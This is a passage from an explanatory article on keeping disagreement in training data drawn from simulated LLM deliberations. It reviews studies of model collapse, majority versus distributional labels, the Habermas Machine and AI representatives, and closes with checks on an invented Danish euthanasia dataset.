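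In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that earlier studies had assumed each generation's output replaces the previous data. In practice, new data are usually added to the old. They trained sequences of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short stories. Replacing the data made later models worse, but adding generated stories to the original ones kept the error steady or reduced it. They also proved that, in a simple linear model, the error grows without limit when new data replace old but stays bounded when the data accumulate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the language experiment shows the value of keeping the original data even when a model wrote them.

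A steady average error doesn't guarantee that rare features survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that generate faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The later faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but seemed to have lost details such as glasses. Minority opinions could similarly disappear while the model's overall performance stayed good.

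Later papers disagree about how well real data protect against collapse. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues found that collapse can persist even when real data are mixed with generated data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that keeps growing, so a model that is permanently somewhat worse hasn't collapsed by their definition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines it as a gradual decline in performance and lists regularly adding new real data among the remedies. Repeated training is also stable in some settings. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in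 deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a structured dataset, though only for a very simplified kind of network.

When training data concern values, the original data worth keeping are people's own judgments, including their disagreements. A developer who mixes simulated consensus with human majority labels keeps some real data but still loses minority judgments, because neither source includes them.

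### Experiments that compare training sets

There appears to be no published experiment that trains one model on agents' agreed answers and another on all the positions from the same discussions, then compares the range of values the two models express. The closest is a study with human judges by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. About three people rated each answer, and they gave differing ratings in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, handling the disagreement in five ways:

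| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes and consensus suppress it. The result counts against training only on unanimous answers, but the smaller amount of data may partly explain it. If people disagreed in 85% of cases, the unanimous set contained only about 15% of the answers.

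Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, although an average also discards disagreement. Majority voting may therefore have done worse because it lost information about how toxic people found an answer, more than because it lost the minority's point of view. Reducing the ratings to yes or no also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198, which fits this explanation. The experiment measured toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o mini, so a model could do very well while giving everyone the same opinion about euthanasia.

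Studies of classifiers, which label text rather than write it, suggest that keeping disagreement in the training data may not be enough. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three ways of training a hate-speech classifier, including one with a separate output for each human annotator. On posts that divided the annotators, all three models still matched the majority about 70% of the time. The model with separate outputs averaged them, so its final answer could lose the minority views it had learned. In a study of sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that training on individual judgments, or on the split between them, had a larger effect on which comments the models judged as annotators did than on how well they matched annotators overall. More encouragingly, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports strong performance from methods that learn several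 annotators' labels together, without much extra training time.

A direct test for simulated discussions would use the same questions and the same number of training examples in both versions, then ask each trained model contested questions it hadn't seen. If the amounts of data differed, the comparison would have the same weakness as Ali and colleagues' unanimous set.

### The case for consensus, and who can consent

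Agreement still has uses. A training set doesn't need a dissenting answer on norms that nearly everyone shares, such as the rule that a doctor must not kill a patient who wants to live. Institutions also need rules they can apply. Where euthanasia is legal, a hospital can't follow five incompatible procedures for the same request, but its staff could carry out the nurse's proposal of two doctors and a waiting period.

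Clear agreement on refusals has a measurable benefit too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt over a safe one. The rate was 3.7% after training on the harmlessness judgments, 52.4% on the helpfulness judgments and 25.1% on both. Mixing the two standards without recording which applied weakened the refusals. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. A developer can also get firmer refusals without treating the judges as if they agreed. When a reward model learned a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that range, the rate on the mixed data fell to 13.4%.

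An agreement can be useful without having authority, though. People who accept a compromise have to live with it and could have refused it. Their acceptance can give others a reason to respect the result, even those who would have preferred a different one. An agent has no such stake in the laws on euthanasia, because it won't grow old or lose a relative under them. It also can't consent on anyone's behalf, so if the agent playing the farmer accepts strict safeguards, no actual farmer has agreed to them.

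Simulated discussions are a reasonable way to find objections and draft compromises, since they may consider more viewpoints than a small team would. A developer could also point out that hardly anyone consents to the values of today's models, whose makers choose most of the rules themselves. But neither point is evidence that a simulated group's approval can replace people's, and calling the result a consensus may hide the fact that the developer still made the decision.

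*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) shows that involving the people concerned can help a model find statements they agree on. Groups of four or five people in Britain wrote opinions on political questions, such as whether to tax unhealthy food. A 70-billion-parameter model drafted statements intended to win the group's agreement, and the same people rated them. When a question had divided a group, a draft won at least some agreement from every member 41% of the time.

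Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two people's opinions without telling anyone. Those people agreed with the resulting statement less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. A well-written statement can therefore leave someone out, and the person left out is well placed to notice. Ding and Ito's *Self-Agreement* has no such check. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it isn't. They trained their model to write statements for a particular group, not to adopt the group's view and repeat it to everyone else.

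### Three kinds of pluralism

The harm from training a model on consensus depends on what kind of variety the model is supposed to have. Sorensen and colleagues proposed three kinds in 2024, and Ali and colleagues summarise them. An Overton pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can answer from a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does.

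Majority labels conflict most directly with distributional pluralism, because they change the proportions of views before training begins. But few users want an assistant whose answers follow a population's proportions. If a patient asked such a model whether euthanasia is acceptable, the answer could depend on chance, with one patient hearing the farmer's view and the next the widower's.

Overton pluralism suits that patient better, and it is compatible with some kinds of consensus. The five agents could agree on a description of their disagreement that explains why the farmer rejects euthanasia, why the widower supports it and what the nurse's safeguards would change. A developer could then mark that description as the better answer in a preference pair. Training on the answer that euthanasia "can be acceptable for terminally ill adults under strict safeguards" would instead teach the model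 to give one position as the answer.

The effect on steerability is harder to predict. A model that rarely gives the farmer's view unprompted may still argue for it well when asked, since preference training can change a model's default answers without erasing what it learned earlier. But if the farmer's reasoning repeatedly appears in the rejected answer, the model may become worse at expressing it on request. A developer can check by asking the model to make the farmer's case before and after training, then having people who share his view judge both versions.

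## Ways to keep disagreement in simulations and training data

A developer can mark an answer that describes a disagreement as the better one only if the agents still disagree after their discussion. Several remedies therefore start earlier, by changing which agents take part and what rules they follow. Others change what the developer records, or involve the people whose views the agents represent.

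### A different model for each perspective

Agents that share a backbone model also share its tendencies, so an obvious remedy is to run each perspective on a different model. Sela tested this in April 2026 with 120 simulated deliberations about child welfare and housing. In each, three agents debated three policies, then seven evaluators read the debate and ranked the policies without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator was instructed to judge by one priority, such as security, efficiency or simplicity. Every agent ran on Mistral 7B in the baseline, while the mixed version ran each evaluator on a different small model.

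The main measure is how far first choices concentrate on one policy:

$$C = \frac{v_{\max}-7/3}{7-7/3},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the number of evaluators who chose the most popular policy. It is 100% when all seven agree and 14.3% when they split three, two and two.

| Policy question | One model | One model per evaluator | One per evaluator, weighted by coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
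| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

In votes, using different models for the evaluators cut the leading policy's average support from 5.6 to 4.5 evaluators on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. This is a large effect for a change that required only consumer hardware.

But a low score doesn't show that the evaluators followed their priorities. Seven evaluators choosing at random would average 28.8%, which is more than the mixed groups scored on housing. Their choices were not random (the pragmatist picked public housing in 91% of runs), but they may have reflected the models more than the priorities. Three evaluators that shared the security priority still behaved quite differently on child welfare. Rotating the models among the priorities would show how much each contributes, but Sela kept the pairings fixed. Mixing backbone models added little diversity in Xu and colleagues'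 survey experiments.

The same child-welfare policy won all 25 single-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed-model runs, so a developer who kept only each run's winning policy would have lost nearly all the disagreement that the extra models added.

Sela then tried to reduce the influence of unreliable evaluators. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning, without its ranking, and scored how well it reflected the assigned priority. Sela used these coherence scores as voting weights. The weights lowered concentration on child welfare, because the evaluators with the weakest reasoning mostly sided with the majority. Concentration rose slightly on housing, because the two highest-scoring evaluators, those for efficiency and risk-taking, both usually favoured deregulation. The weights changed the winning policy in 19 of 35 housing runs.

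The scores may also partly measure vocabulary. An evaluator that values security sounds coherent when it supports a "proven" programme, but deregulation is harder to defend on the same grounds. A quality filter could therefore penalise people's less predictable combinations of values and conclusions. Sela recommends reporting results with and without the weights.

Three earlier designs that drew on the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers, failed. When evaluators read summaries of everyone's critiques, they switched to whichever policy nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had chosen at first. Showing each evaluator only the critique from its natural opponent didn't help, since one counter-argument could be enough to change its position. When evaluators reread their own reasoning instead, no vote changed in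 ten runs. Sela concludes that models of about 8 billion parameters either keep a position or abandon it completely, and can't consider an objection and reject it. Larger models may do better, but keeping the evaluators apart is safer with small ones.

### Private answers and limited contact

Keeping agents apart can't help if they would give the same answer anyway, as Shao's reasoning agents usually did on the card puzzle. Isolation also removes the useful part of a discussion, in which one agent notices a harm that the others missed.

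A developer can keep that benefit and still record the original disagreement by asking each agent for a private answer before the discussion and another after it. In the invented discussion of euthanasia, the private ratings show a disagreement that the final statement leaves out.

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such designs. The developer chooses which agents see which answers, and can have a group answer in parallel without any contact. The software can also build personas from respondents to a US national election survey. In three experiments, simulated focus groups of liberals or conservatives helped write text for those audiences. Real members of the audience chose it over a single model's text in 75% of trials. The result suggests that feedback from personas is useful, but a text's appeal to one audience is weak evidence of how many views a discussion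 preserves.

Preserving disagreement by limiting contact between agents also requires limiting how long they interact. In averaging models, a sparse network delays agreement but doesn't prevent it, as long as everyone remains connected. Changing other settings is not an easy substitute for these limits, since none of the interventions Kong and colleagues tried in long conversations reliably restored a wider range of meaning.

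### Beliefs stored outside the model

Another way to prevent drift is to stop the language model from deciding what an agent believes. Akbar and colleagues leave that to a formula in their Bayesian belief layer, from September 2026. Each agent keeps two tallies, $n^+$ for a proposal and $n^-$ against it, and its belief is $n^+/(n^+ + n^-)$. The model reads each comment as a number $e$ from 0 to 1, depending on how strongly it supports the proposal. The tallies then change as follows:

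$$\begin{aligned} n^+ &\leftarrow n_0^+ + 0.7\,(n^+-n_0^+) + e,\\ n^- &\leftarrow n_0^- + 0.7\,(n^--n_0^-) + (1-e). \end{aligned}$$

The starting tallies, $n_0^+$ and $n_0^-$, keep their full weight, but everything the agent hears later loses 30% of its weight with each new comment. The sum of the starting tallies, $s$, determines how stubborn the agent is.

Suppose two agents start with a belief of 0.9 and hear a comment with $e = 0.2$. The first, with $s = 1$, drops to 0.55, while the second, with $s = 16$, drops only to 0.86. Because of the fading, later evidence never adds up to more than $1/(1-0.7)$, or about 3.3 units. Repeated comments like this one can therefore account for at most 3.3/(16 + 3.3), or 17%, of the second agent's belief, which settles at 0.78. The first agent's belief settles at 0.36.

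The method gives a developer precise control. In groups with stubborn camps at both ends and persuadable agents between them, the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted 93% to 99% of the variation in final beliefs, depending on the backbone model. When Akbar and colleagues removed the fading, the same kind of group returned to near-consensus. The layer also logs every change of belief, and Akbar and colleagues used this log to detect the misreadings that made some models' agents drift. However, every comment requires two calls to a language model.

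But the disagreement that survives is what the developer put in. The 17% limit applies to good and bad arguments alike, because $e$ measures how strongly a comment supports one side, not whether it is true or relevant. If the disability-rights campaigner presented conclusive evidence that legal safeguards fail, a stubborn widower would change his position no more than if she had asserted it just as strongly without evidence.

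Fixed beliefs can represent real disagreement if the settings come from people. A survey can supply the starting beliefs, and recorded discussions the stubbornness. In the DEBATE experiments, for example, a partner's opinion had a weight of 8% in people's private opinions. An agent with stubbornness $s$ gives the first comment it hears a weight of $1/(s+1)$, so an $s$ of about 11.5 would match this figure. That would still be a crude fit, and Akbar and colleagues compared their agents only with classical theory. If the settings are invented, the layer only stores the developer's assumptions, but it makes them visible and easy to vary, which an instruction to "be stubborn" does not.

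### Recording more than the winner

Disagreement that survives the discussion is still lost if the dataset keeps only one answer per question. A fuller record of the euthanasia discussion would contain the private ratings from before and after, the statement that all five agents endorsed, and the remaining objections of the farmer and the widower in their own words. It would also list unresolved questions, such as whether people who aren't dying should qualify. Wan and colleagues propose a shared ledger of evidence and explicit tracking of caveats, so that important facts don't drop out before the group agrees, but they leave testing this to future work.

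An unresolved discussion can be a useful record. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorts cases into four states by whether the agents reach the same decision and whether their reasoning is similar. The state determines whether the system decides, inquires further or escalates the case. In a content-moderation test, disagreement between agents with similar reasoning was the strongest sign of a conflict among people over norms.

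Vote shares are the easiest part of the record to train on. If 60% of judges choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, the training target becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) instead of (1, 0, 0). The usual loss,

$$-\sum_c p_c \log q_c,$$

is then lowest when the model's probabilities $q_c$ equal the judges' shares $p_c$. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of target in classifiers for ambiguous photographs, politeness and logical inference. Training on shares raised accuracy on inference from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks. The gap between the model's probabilities and the judges' shares, measured by KL divergence, fell by 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for inference. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but these three results average 20%.)

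The main drawback is that each item needs between about 7 and 100 human judgments. Agents could supply the votes cheaply, but the vote shares would then reflect the agents' opinions instead of people's.

### Training on distributions of answers

Chatbots are harder to train this way than classifiers, because they write free text instead of choosing from a short list. Researchers have mostly started with survey questions, which have fixed options. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B to match the shares of Americans who chose each answer in opinion surveys.

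Jo measured success with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that answers have to move to turn one distribution into another. For example, survey ratings of 2, 5, 7, 10 and 10 have the same mean, 6.8, as agents' ratings of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8. But matching the ratings in order gives gaps of 3, 1, 0, 2 and 2, so the distance is their average, 1.6.

In Jo's experiment, training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. Adjusting the temperature, with one setting for all questions, reduced it to 0.17 without any retraining, which is over half of the improvement. Training one version to learn the distribution of answers to game-show questions also unexpectedly reduced its creative ability.

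*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training on a much larger collection of surveys brought models 32% to 46% closer to the answers of particular groups than the best existing methods did. Models from *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), which covers a wider variety of tasks, had the best-calibrated probabilities in 9 of 15 comparisons, while ordinary instruction training made calibration worse in all 10 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen models.

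A developer can match a population's answers without making an assistant choose a moral view at random. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual single reward model with several, whose weights add up to 1. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with a total weight of 0.6 should score A higher. The developer trains a separate chatbot with each reward model, and can then show users several answers, combine them into one, or let users choose a perspective.

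Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can come close to the true shares. For an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, the number of models needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard, and training and running several chatbots costs more than running one. They also show that a developer can remove extreme reward models without losing much accuracy. This is a sensible protection against abusive views, but a model counts as extreme if it disagrees with the population unusually often, and one that represents the farmer might do that.

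Vote shares don't record which views go together. If half the agents support euthanasia and half support a ban on abortion, the two shares don't show whether these are the same agents. As Halpern and colleagues note, infinitely many populations can produce the same shares. A dataset should therefore use an identifier for each agent to link that agent's answers across questions.

### What human approval adds

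Even a complete record of a simulation doesn't show whether the people it represents would accept the outcome. Bakker and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by asking them. Their system drafted 16 statements, and a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, given the opinion that the participant had written. The system then combined the predictions $u_i$ for the $n$ participants:

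$$W = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

When $\alpha = 0$, this is the average score, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the lowest score in the group. In the earlier euthanasia example, the draft that neglects the farmer has the higher average, 0.76 to 0.70, but with $\alpha = 2$ the draft that suits all five people equally scores higher, 0.70 to 0.53. In the actual experiments, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to participants' ratings. Participants preferred the best draft to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. Paying the participants cost about £46,000.

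In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and uses these rankings to hold a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, write critiques of the winner and vote again on revised versions. In the experiments, 5,734 people in Britain took part.

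Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons, although the mediators were other participants with some training, not professionals. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge, so exposure to other views alone doesn't explain the change.

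The critiques gave people who disagreed a way to influence the result. In groups that started out divided, an average of 29% of members were in the minority, and minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. However, Tessler and colleagues calculated these weights from each text's position on a single line between agreement and disagreement, so the weights can't show whether a specific objection survived. Outside readers found no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority view.

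Opinions shifted towards the majority overall. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and minorities grew in 20% to 26%. A third of the time, participants said at the end that their original opinion expressed their view better than the group's statement did. A dataset of only the final statements would leave out those original opinions.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement need not express a single view. People may endorse one because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement". Such a statement would make excellent training data, but a high approval rating alone doesn't distinguish it from a compromise that hides the disagreement. Approval may also depend on how people see the mediator. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an objection by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its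 design and thought it objective. The simulated election may also treat people unequally. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English.

### Models that stand in for individuals

Asking people to comment on every draft is slow, so Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to write the critiques that particular people would write. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on thousands of critiques from the Habermas Machine experiments, then tested them on people whose critiques were not in the training data.

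One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The small fine-tuned model generated a reply that agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well", and left out the objection. The larger model's reply also agreed, but included a warning that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people leave.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative doesn't need to reproduce a person's exact words if the group reaches an equally good outcome for that person. With critiques from fine-tuned representatives, a model predicted about the same approval of the final statement as with the real critiques. No participant judged a statement that resulted from these substitutions. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, so a poor representative of a lone dissenter can pass this test if the mediator would have ignored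 the real person too. Jarrett and colleagues intend the representatives for testing procedures in simulation and say they shouldn't replace people in real decisions. Fine-tuning on human debates has a similar limit, since it corrected the average amount of convergence better than it predicted any one person's change of mind.

### Checking one dataset

Suppose a developer has simulated 500 discussions among agents representing Danish adults about whether euthanasia is acceptable, and wants to train a model on the final answers. In the European Values Study, Danes gave euthanasia an average rating of 6.79 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.84. The simulation results below are invented, but the checks would work the same way on real data.

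1. **Compare the starting diversity with a survey.** The agents' private first ratings have a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 1.7. The mean is almost perfect, but 40% of the spread is missing before anyone speaks. The developer has to fix the personas or take the starting ratings from the survey, because changes to the discussion can't supply the missing views. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of ratings would also reveal differences in shape, such as a missing camp at one end.

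2. **Vary the starting opinions.** Groups that start with a mean of 3 finish at 6.0, and groups that start at 8 finish at 7.0. A gap of five points has shrunk to one, so the starting mean has a weight of only 0.2 in the result. The other 0.8 belongs to a position that the backbone favours, which works out at 6.75. The Danish simulation looks accurate only because this happens to be close to the Danish average. If the same pattern held for agents representing Kosovars, whose real average is 1.52, they would finish at about 5.7.

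3. **Swap the backbone model.** With the same personas, prompts and starting ratings, three other models finish at 5.2, 6.9 and 8.1. If ratings of 6 and above count as yes, the first model reverses the answer. The developer shouldn't use a label that depends on this choice. Agreement between all four models would have been only weak reassurance, since different models often lean the same way. If each persona has its own model, the developer should also rotate the models among the personas.

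4. **Compare positions before and after discussion.** The standard deviation of the private ratings falls from 1.7 to 0.6. In a control group that answers twice without talking, it falls to 1.5, so discussion accounts for 0.9 of the 1.1 points lost. The agents lost 65% of their spread, while the people in Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory's study of moral dilemmas lost about a quarter. The developer should also count how many agents changed sides and in which direction.

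Three starting points, four backbones, and versions with and without discussion make 24 combinations. Running each one 20 times would take 480 runs, nearly as many as the dataset itself requires, so the checks would roughly double the computation needed for the simulation.

This dataset fails every check, so its final answers shouldn't be used as labels. The transcripts may still contain arguments and possible safeguards worth keeping. The developer could use them to draft a description of the disagreement and take the share of people on each side from the survey. The developer could then ask Danes who accept euthanasia and Danes who reject it whether the draft states their reasons fairly.
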